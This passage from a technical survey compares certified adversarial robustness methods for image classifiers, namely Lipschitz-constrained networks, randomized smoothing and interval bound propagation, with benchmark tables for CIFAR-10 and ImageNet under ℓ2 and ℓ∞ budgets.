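where V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors at right angles to that space alone. It is orthogonal whatever the values in V, so training can adjust V freely. For convolutions, the method applies the same formula after a Fourier transform.

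LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to two billion parameters, updates its orthogonal matrices directly rather than through such a formula. At every step, its optimizer multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a short series. After each epoch, it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

A deterministic certificate is valid only if its bound on L is correct. Lai and colleagues note that one earlier construction, which cuts off an infinite series, can produce layers with a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that another construction lost orthogonality during training when they changed how its weights were initialised. Their own formula is exact apart from rounding.

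### Why the constraint costs accuracy

Keeping the bound tight rules out many standard components. Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the substitutes that Hu, Zou and their co-authors tried were not competitive. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image or invert its sign but cannot blur it or detect an edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

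The usual training loss, cross-entropy, also suits these networks poorly. It converts scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. With the gap of 0.7 from the example above and nine other classes tied for second place, the correct class gets a probability of only 18%, even though the image is classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.49. An ordinary network could nearly remove the penalty by multiplying all its scores by ten, which would raise the probability to 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot rescale its scores this way, so training keeps widening the gaps of images that are already correct and does less to correct those that are still wrong.

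There is good evidence that Lipschitz networks have underfitted their training data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) starts with a network that could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding eight large dense layers, which would encourage overfitting in an ordinary network, raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%. Making the dense layers orthogonal and adding residual connections to them raised it to 75.6%.

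All these versions trained on a mixture of real and diffusion-generated images. Switching to a better diffusion model, discarding its least convincing images and using three generated images for each real one raised the figure to 78.1%. The same network reached 69.2% with real images alone and 75.4% with generated images alone. The researchers attribute this to generated images being easier to classify on average. A network with little capacity can waste much of it on memorising outliers, and a larger share of easy images leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary between typical ones.

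In their theoretical account, Lai and colleagues prove that if a network has low complexity, its average margin loss on the training set cannot be much below its error rate on new images. The margin loss counts images with too small a gap as partial errors. The paper bounds the complexity by L/τ times the average length of an input vector, where τ is the required gap. The direction of the argument is plausible, but the bound is too loose to explain any measured loss. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 1 the complexity bound is about 28, while the margin loss never exceeds 1.

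Their remedy is a loss that shrinks for images whose gap is already large, so that training focuses on the others. Together with the new layers and a change to how the network reduces image size, it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 47.3% to 49.3%. Adding the loss alone to the older architecture raised clean accuracy by half a point and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 1.8 points.

The choice of target radius matters much more. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt twice on ImageNet, and clean accuracy was 57.0% with a target radius of 36/255 and 41.0% with a target radius of 1. The target radius has much the same role as σ in smoothing.

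### Whether the function class is to blame

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks are not inherently less accurate. Every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if its value is unknown. Dividing the network's scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that ranks the classes in the same order for every image, so it assigns the same labels and has the same accuracy.

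Rescaling does not improve the certificates, because it shrinks the gaps by the same factor. For a two-class problem, however, let f(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz however intricate the boundary, and its absolute value is exactly how far an attacker has to move x to reach the boundary. In principle, then, the constraint reduces neither accuracy nor certified radius. The distance between images of different classes limits both, and earlier work cited by Hu, Zou and their co-authors found enough separation in many standard datasets for perfect certified accuracy at the usual radii.

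Béthune and colleagues supported the claim by training a 1-Lipschitz network to fit randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy, which would be impossible if the constraint prevented complicated boundaries. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy after they tuned the loss, mainly by adjusting a multiplier applied to the scores before the cross-entropy. A large multiplier makes even a small gap between scores count as a confident answer, so training concentrates on getting labels right. A small one rewards wide gaps. As the multiplier approaches zero, training produces the classifier with the greatest average certificate, counting mistakes as negative. That classifier can be wrong almost half the time even on two classes that do not overlap.

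These results refute the claim that 1-Lipschitz functions cannot represent accurate classifiers, but they do not show that a network of practical size can learn one with large gaps. Hu, Zou and their co-authors summarise a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke as showing that a smooth fit to the data can need d times as many parameters as one that isn't smooth, where d is the input dimension (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Béthune's group also found that, for a fixed architecture, clean accuracy fell as they tuned the loss for robustness. Limited size, limited data and the choice of training objective therefore best explain why current Lipschitz networks are less accurate.

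LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Increasing the model from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, whereas underfitting had held earlier networks back. Generated images allowed them to keep scaling.

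### Smoothing also bounds the slope

A smoothed classifier also has a Lipschitz certificate. As the proof of the smoothing theorem showed, a perturbation δ can lower the probability of a label from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This means that Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and by symmetry it rises by at most the same amount, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. A more general theorem by Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, reduces to this bound for ordinary probabilities.

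If each class's score is σΦ⁻¹(p), every score is 1-Lipschitz and the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores. The gap is divided by 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, so the top score could fall and the second rise, each by as much as the distance the input moves. With two classes, the scores are equal and opposite, so half the gap is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

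Both methods certify an image by dividing a gap by a known limit on the slope. A Lipschitz network's weights impose that limit layer by layer. In smoothing, averaging over the noise imposes it, however steep the base classifier is. Smoothing can therefore use batch normalisation, attention and pretrained transformers, which are hard to combine with a tight layer-by-layer bound.

This view also shows that smoothing has no advantage in principle. For any smoothed classifier with two classes, the function σΦ⁻¹(p_A), negated where the second class is predicted, is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same labels and certified radii. But smoothing with a fixed σ cannot always match the labels and radii of a 1-Lipschitz function. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, and the base classifier labels every point correctly. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.85 at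 the centre, whereas the signed distance to the boundary certifies the full radius of 1. A large enough Lipschitz network could in theory approximate either function arbitrarily closely, so where smoothing does better in practice, it must be because its classifiers are easier to train.

### Combining the two limits

Delattre and colleagues asked what happens when a smoothed network is itself Lipschitz. If each class probability of the base network has slope at most L, and the noise level is σ, the averaged probability has slope at most

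L · erf(1/(2√2 Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. This is never larger than L, the limit from the weights, or 1/(σ√(2π)), the limit from the noise. The combination helps most when those two limits are equal. The slope is then about 21% lower than either gives alone, and the same gap certifies a radius about 26% larger.

They tested this on one CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, trained with noise. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

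| Bound on the slope | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 40.0 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 0.004 s |
| Noise only | 47.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.9 s |
| Both | 52.6 | 39.1 | 21.9 | 13.5 | 0.9 s |

The combined bound is best at every radius, but the smoothing baseline is weak. It calculates the radius by dividing the gap between probabilities by a slope instead of using the Φ⁻¹ formula, which gives much larger radii for confident predictions. Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of images at a radius of 0.5 with that formula. The experiment shows that combining the two limits gives a better bound than either alone, but not that the combination beats a stronger smoothing baseline.

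The same paper's more useful result for large models is a smoothing procedure that averages class probabilities instead of counting votes as the standard procedure does. It also chooses how to convert scores to probabilities separately for each image, and it uses a confidence bound that tightens when the averaged values vary little. Applied to the diffusion-denoised classifier of Carlini and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 79.9% to 80.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 51.6% to 53.9%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were about two points at most radii. That classifier's weights have no Lipschitz constraint, so these gains came from handling the samples better.

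### CIFAR-10 at matched radii

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, while papers on smoothing usually start at 0.25. In the table below, the smoothing figures marked "about" are estimated by linear interpolation between published radii. All figures are percentages, and each row describes one classifier. The first row is the Gaussian-trained network that Sun and colleagues tested, and the fifth is Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer, both with σ = 0.25.

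| Classifier | Additional data | Radius 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Gaussian training | None | 81.3 | about 73 | about 65 | about 55 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser and transformer | ImageNet-21k | 91.2 | about 84 | about 78 | about 70 |
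| BRONet | Generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

BRONet and the Gaussian-trained smoothed classifier have almost the same clean accuracy, but the smoothed classifier certifies two or three points more at a radius of 0.14, about seven more at 0.28 and more than twelve more at 0.42. The larger LipNeXt matches the smoothed classifier at 0.14 and has a clean accuracy almost four points higher, but it certifies fewer images at 0.28. The conclusion at 0.42 does not depend on the estimates, because the smoothed classifier certifies 50.0% of images even at 0.5, which is more than any Lipschitz network without additional data certifies at 0.42.

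The pattern is similar with additional data. LipNeXt has the highest clean accuracy in the table but trails smoothing by about three points at a radius of 0.14 and by about 14 points at 0.42. A Lipschitz network is therefore the better choice on CIFAR-10 if clean accuracy matters most and a radius of 0.14 or less is enough.

The two kinds of additional data are hard to compare. The transformer's developers pretrained it on real, labelled photographs. The generated images came from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, but Hu and colleagues discarded the least convincing fifth of them with the help of a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. The Lipschitz results therefore also relied on outside data, though less directly. Outside data is not needed to explain smoothing's lead at larger radii. The fine-tuned Wide ResNet described earlier, which saw no images from outside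 CIFAR-10, certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5 with a diffusion denoiser, above LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. However, its clean accuracy of 85.9% was almost seven points below LipNeXt's.

Beyond 0.42, the most direct evidence comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which tested Lipschitz networks at the radii that smoothing papers use. Each cell gives the certified accuracy, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets:

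| Method | Additional data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | None | 61 (77) | 43 (66) | 32 (66) | 22 (66) |
| DRT | None | 70.4 (81.5) | 60.2 (72.6) | 50.5 (71.9) | 39.8 (56.1) |
| Diffusion denoiser and transformer | ImageNet-21k | 79.3 (91.2) | 65.5 (91.2) | 48.7 (87.3) | 35.5 (81.5) |
| Lipschitz network | Generated images | 69.5 (87.0) | 52.2 (74.3) | 41.7 (70.0) | 35.1 (68.1) |

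The Lipschitz network beats the 2019 results at every radius, by about nine points at 0.25 and 13 at 1.0, but it never beats the best smoothing method in the table. At a radius of 1.0, it certifies as many images as the diffusion-denoised transformer, but its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. DRT certifies almost five points more than the Lipschitz network at that radius, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Each radius in the last row has its own training settings, so the clean accuracies differ and the row has the same weakness as a curve drawn from the best σ at each radius. These Lipschitz results predate LipNeXt, whose published CIFAR-10 figures stop at a radius of 0.42.

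### ImageNet

The first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, in 2023, covered 35.0% of images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). BRONet and LipNeXt have raised this to about 41%. The smoothing papers report no results below a radius of 0.5, but a certificate at 0.5 also holds at 36/255, so their figures at 0.5 are lower bounds for 36/255. The ResNet-50 rows come from *DiffSmooth*.

| Classifier | Parameters | Additional data | Radius 0 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
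|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | Generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 | 2 billion | None | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 | 2 billion | None | 41.0 | not reported | 22.4 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.25 | 26 million | None | 66.4 | at least 48.6 | 0 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 26 million | None | 56.8 | at least 45.2 | 37.0 |
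| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT, σ = 0.5 | 857 million | ImageNet-21k | 77.1 | at least 67.8 | 54.3 |

A smoothed ResNet-50 like the one Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019 beats LipNeXt at both radii, and neither used additional data. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is almost 15 percentage points higher, and its clean accuracy is almost 16 points higher. Raising σ to 1.0 lowers its clean accuracy to 43.6%, close to LipNeXt's, but it still certifies 32.2% of images at that radius. At the small radius, the true gap is wider than the lower bounds show. In the test on 2,048 images described earlier, the 2019 network with σ = 0.5 certified 56.1% at a radius of 0.14, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%.

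Model size cannot explain this difference, because LipNeXt has nearly 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The choice of test images cannot explain it either. Lipschitz networks are fast enough to test on all 50,000 validation images, while smoothing papers use smaller samples, but a 15-point difference is far larger than the sampling error of those samples. The diffusion-denoised BEiT had a large amount of additional labelled data, so its 32-point lead at a radius of 1.0 overstates the advantage of smoothing as a method.

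The large number of classes may be part of the reason. The correct class must score well above all 999 others, and the closest competing class keeps changing during training. Hu, Zou and their co-authors found that it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images early in training on a dataset with 200 classes, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. A loss that widens the gap over only the closest class can then undo earlier progress, so they devised one that widens the gap over all the other classes together. LipNeXt also uses this loss.

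Accuracy continues to improve with larger networks. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times wider, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But this took about sixteen times as many parameters, and on the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point to each measure. At that rate, size alone would not close a 15-point gap. More data might close it, since these networks were trained only on ImageNet and the researchers name large image-text datasets as the next step.

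### Computation and certainty

None of these comparisons holds the computation per image fixed. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one pass, while the smoothed classifiers above needed 10,000 or 100,000. In the experiment by Delattre and colleagues, smoothing the same network with 10,000 noisy copies of each image took more than 200 times as long as certifying it from its weights.

The guarantees also differ, since a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. Reducing that chance below the usual 0.1% weakens the certificate only slightly when one class has a clear majority of the noisy samples, because the confidence bound changes slowly with the permitted failure rate.

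Smoothing loses its lead over Lipschitz networks when a system can run only a few passes per image, and only the Lipschitz network can then certify a useful radius. With ten noisy copies, even a unanimous vote shows only that p_A is above 0.501 at the usual confidence, so the certified radius is practically zero. With 100 copies, the largest certifiable radius is 1.5σ, or 0.38 for σ = 0.25, and only images with a nearly unanimous vote come close to it.

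## Bound propagation compared with smoothing in the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ∞ budget ε suits bound propagation because it gives each pixel value its own interval, and the method works with intervals throughout. Smoothing has to certify an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, to cover the same changes. Even so, smoothing does at least as well as bound propagation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and better on ImageNet at 1/255, but much worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

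### How intervals pass through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit in a network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe each interval by its centre and half-width. Each pixel's interval starts with a half-width of ε. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres c into Wc + b and the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU activation then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. At the last layer, the method computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score, and certifies the image if all these bounds are positive.

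A tiny network shows where the bounds become loose. Its input is a single pixel x = 0.5, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. Two identical hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the lead of the correct class is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The two units always cancel, so the lead is always 0.1 and no attack can succeed. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The pixel lies in the interval [0.4, 0.6].
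2. Each hidden unit therefore lies in [0.4, 0.6].
3. The lowest possible difference between the units is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the highest is 0.2.
4. Adding 0.1 puts the lead in [−0.1, 0.3]. The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the image.

The method treats the two units as if they could vary independently. If the output weights are w and −w instead of 1 and −1, the lower bound becomes 0.1 − 0.2w, which is positive only when w is below 0.5. Training for certificates will therefore shrink w, even though w has no effect on the output.

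Shrinking those weights does no harm here, but networks also use cancellation to extract information. Suppose two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, feed the hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels x₁ and leaves 2x₂. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the true range of the result is 0.2 to 0.6, but IBP gives 0 to 0.8, which is twice as wide.

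For two layers without a ReLU between them, the exact half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The two agree only if no terms cancel in the product W₂W₁. Small weights, or weights whose effects never cancel, can keep the intervals narrow, but either restricts the features the network can compute, which lowers clean accuracy.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that this weakness is unavoidable. For any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove at least one valid robustness claim about those points.

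Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 lie on a line, and the middle one is in a different class from the other two. Intervals of any radius below 1 around the points do not overlap, so a classifier can be robust at every such radius. The score 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is one example, since it equals 1 − |x| and is positive exactly between −1 and 1. But on the interval of radius r around 0, IBP bounds the two ReLU terms separately, as if both could equal r at once. Its lower bound on the score is therefore 1 − 2r, and it certifies the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5.

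A network with the score c − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), where c is a small positive constant, does better. Its score equals c throughout the middle interval, and IBP computes this value exactly. At the outer points, the proof works for radii below 1 − c. A small enough c therefore covers any given radius below 1, but no single c covers them all.

The theorem rules out a perfect network for interval analysis, but in this example IBP can come arbitrarily close to the limit. A second result by Mirman and colleagues is stronger but covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, they construct a set of points spaced 2 apart that no such network can provably classify at that radius. The number of points is at most proportional to 1/α. Neither theorem establishes how much accuracy a deep network must lose on photographs.

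### Trading tight bounds for accuracy

Plain IBP training computes the loss from the worst-case bounds instead of the actual scores. Tighter bounds exist, but training with them has generally worked less well. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother loss that interval bounds give. Later methods keep the intervals but rely on them less:

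- SABR first attacks the training image to find a damaging perturbation, then propagates a small box around the attacked image instead of the full set of permitted inputs.
- MTL-IBP adds two losses, α times the IBP loss and 1 − α times the loss on an attacked image.

Neither training loss bounds the worst case over the whole budget, so the network can keep useful weights that plain IBP would suppress. The network's intervals are then often too wide to certify an image directly, so certification after training uses a slower verifier based on branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem by fixing whether a ReLU is on or off, bounds each case separately, and continues until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

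In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, the larger perturbation budget required much tighter bounds. The best α for MTL-IBP was 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and the best SABR box had 1% of the full width at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255.

The same paper gives an unusually direct measure of what verifiability costs. De Palma trained a seven-layer network with adversarial training alone, then used it as a teacher for a second network with the same architecture. The second network combines attacked scores with interval bounds and also learns to imitate the teacher's internal features. This method is called CC-Dist. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images:

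| Budget | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

Making the network verifiable lowers clean accuracy by about seven points at 2/255 and 23 at 8/255, in addition to any loss from adversarial training. At 8/255, certified accuracy is within a point of accuracy under attack, so a stronger verifier could hardly improve it. The remaining loss comes from the restrictions that training imposes on the network.

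### Current results on CIFAR-10

Certified training always trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and papers have usually reported one compromise for each method. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared whole tradeoff curves. For each method and budget, they ran an automated search over 300 combinations of training settings and kept each combination unless another improved one accuracy without lowering the other.

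The next table includes one point from each of their curves, together with CC-Dist averaged over six runs. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses tighter linear bounds for the final layer, and SortNet is a Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm. Each method trains a separate network for each budget. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
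|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 55.1 | 33.8 |
| SABR | 82.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

The newer methods improve on plain IBP by about nine points on both measures at 2/255, but by almost nothing at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found only small differences between methods along the combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy at the end where clean accuracy was high, while SABR and MTL-IBP led where certified accuracy was highest.

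Part of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore came from poor tuning of the older methods. A well-known earlier version of IBP reached 48.9% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at 8/255. The search found settings that raised clean accuracy by almost four points without lowering certified accuracy. One important change was keeping more weight on the ordinary loss while the training budget grew from zero to its final value, a step that later papers had dropped.

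All these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues both did this to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at 2/255 with a separate validation set, every curve was worse. They treat differences of half a point or less as insignificant, since retraining with a different random seed can change the result by that much.

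### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

SortNet certifies about five percentage points more images than any ReLU network in the table at 8/255, with similar clean accuracy. It descends from the ℓ∞-distance network, whose units compute

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where x is the list of inputs to the unit, w a stored list of the same length and b a constant. The first term is the largest difference between an input and the corresponding stored value. If no input changes by more than ε, this largest difference cannot change by more than ε either. The same holds for the next layer, and so on to the output, so the bound does not loosen with depth. The label is safe whenever the top score leads the runner-up by more than 2ε.

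Such a unit is hard to train because its output depends only on the input with the largest difference. A SortNet unit sorts all the differences by size and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If two lists differ by at most ε in each position, their sorted versions do too, so the unit keeps the same guarantee. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that an ℓ∞-distance network is the special case in which the largest difference has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

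SortNet probably leads at 8/255 because its bound is tight by design. At that budget a ReLU network has to learn narrow intervals, which greatly reduces its accuracy, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. At 2/255 a ReLU network can keep its intervals fairly wide and rely on branch and bound to complete the proofs. SortNet then gains little from its tight bound, and its clean accuracy is about 14 points lower than CC-Dist's.

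Lipschitz networks for the ℓ2 norm are no substitute for bound propagation here, because their guarantees must be converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, as with smoothing. BRONet certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, just short of the 0.43 needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Its certified accuracy after conversion is therefore at most 42.5%, although Lai and colleagues report 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with that ℓ∞ budget.

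### Smoothing at 2/255

Despite their paper's title, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, found that smoothing beat the deterministic methods of the time at 2/255. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.12. The loss penalised wrong labels on noisy images. It also penalised any change in the network's prediction when an attacker moved the image by up to 0.435 in the ℓ2 norm before the noise was added, an approach called TRADES. They then certified the network in the usual way and divided each ℓ2 radius by √d. The other figures come from the original papers or their published data, and the comparison excludes methods with pretraining, additional data or several combined networks:

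| Method | Clean (%) | Certified at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with TRADES | 78.8 | 62.6 |
| Smoothing with SmoothAdv | 82.1 | 60.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| IBP | 70.2 | 50.0 |

Three other deterministic methods certified between 45.9% and 53.9% of images, with clean accuracies below 70%. Smoothing did better even though the chosen noise level made certification difficult. The required radius is 3.6 times σ, so an image could be certified only if at most three of its 100,000 noisy copies received a different label.

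Deterministic methods have since gained about ten points on both measures and overtaken these two smoothed classifiers, but smoothing has improved too. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, so the fine-tuned Wide ResNet with a diffusion denoiser certifies at least 63.8% of images at that budget. Its clean accuracy is 85.9%, and it uses no outside images. CC-Dist certifies a similar 64.4%, but its clean accuracy is four points lower. With a pretrained vision transformer, smoothing reaches 91.2% clean accuracy and certifies at least 65.5% of images.

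The smoothed classifiers are much larger than the seven-layer networks used in most work on IBP, but it is not clear that a larger network would help deterministic certification. De Palma also applied CC-Dist to an 18-layer residual network, which reached 74.0% clean accuracy and 53.6% certified accuracy. The certified figure comes from a weaker verifier, but that cannot explain the fall in clean accuracy.

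Deterministic certificates are not necessarily quicker to compute either. From the first 500 images, De Palma estimated that verifying the CC-Dist network on all 10,000 test images would take about 30 hours at 2/255, or 11 seconds per image. At 8/255, where training produces much tighter intervals, the estimate falls to about one second per image. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for smoothing in 2019, on different hardware. The CC-Dist network needs a single pass to predict a label without a certificate, at either budget.

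Blum and colleagues also tested how the certified ℓ∞ radius depends on image size. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes, which supports their prediction that the radius scales with σ/√d. The similar curves also show that doubling the noise did little harm, since enlarging an image spreads the same content over more pixels.

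### Smoothing at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, the conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The 2019 smoothed classifier with σ = 1.0 has a clean accuracy of 47% and certifies 14% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so it certifies at most 14% at 8/255. The earlier version of IBP has a clean accuracy of 49% and certifies 35% at 8/255.

Better training narrows the gap but does not close it. With σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv certifies 24.0% of images at a radius of 1.5 and 18.4% at 2.0, which suggests about 21% at 1.74. Its clean accuracy is 43.7%, so tuned IBP is ahead by about 14 points in certified accuracy and nine in clean accuracy. Consistency regularization with σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 64.1%, higher than any network in the table of deterministic results at 8/255, but certifies at most 22.6% of images. The fine-tuned dual method, which chooses σ for each image, has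 a clean accuracy of 70.5% but certifies at most 12.5%.

SortNet's lead does not depend on interpolation. Among the valid smoothing certificates described earlier, DRT's combined networks have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, at 39.8%. SortNet certifies 40.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and a smoothing certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the same perturbations.

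Smoothing certifies a much larger region than the task requires. Within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, only perturbations that change every pixel value by the full 8/255 have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains perturbations that turn a pixel from black to white, which the budget forbids. At 2/255, light noise is enough to certify the larger region. At 8/255, the sampling limit of 3.8σ requires σ to be at least 0.46, and most images then don't get the nearly unanimous votes needed for certification.

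### ImageNet

Most deterministic results for the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet use images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 1/255. In this setting, De Palma reports a clean accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1% for CC-Dist, averaged over six runs. The corresponding figures are 14.8% and 9.5% for SortNet, and 16.0% and 6.1% for an early IBP result. The adversarially trained teacher model for CC-Dist reached 40.3% on clean images and 25.3% under attack, but the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested.

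These certificates can be compared with smoothing results on full-size images. If the reduction to 64 by 64 averages neighbouring pixels, it cannot increase the largest change to any pixel value, so a classifier that shrinks a full-size image and then applies CC-Dist would keep CC-Dist's certificate at 1/255.

For smoothing on 224-by-224 images, a budget of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and 2/255 requires 3.04. The table uses the published results at 1.5 and 3.0, so its smoothing figures are very slightly too high. All figures are percentages:

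| Classifier | Additional data | Clean | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, 64 by 64 | None | 28.6 | 14.1 | not reported |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | None | 57 | 29 | 0 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 1.0 | None | 44 | 26 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet-21k | 77.1 | 38.1 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT, σ = 1.0 | ImageNet-21k | 60.0 | 35.5 | 13.1 |
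| *DensePure*, σ = 1.0 | ImageNet-21k | 67.8 | 50.0 | 25.8 |

Even the 2019 ResNet-50 has about twice the clean accuracy of CC-Dist and twice its certified accuracy at 1/255, without additional data, even though the norm conversion divides smoothing's certified radius by 388. CC-Dist's small images partly explain the gap because they are harder to recognise, but its teacher did much better on the same images. Interval-based training evidently works poorly with 1,000 classes, as Lipschitz networks do in the ℓ2 norm.

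At 2/255, smoothing can still certify some full-size images, but only with σ = 1.0. *DensePure* achieves the 25.8% in the table by running its diffusion model millions of times for each image. Neither De Palma nor Kaulen and colleagues report deterministic results for full-size ImageNet at this budget, so it is unclear which approach would do better. At 8/255, the sampling limit would prevent smoothing from certifying any image at the usual noise levels.

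## Proofs that smoothing needs growing noise in the ℓ∞ norm

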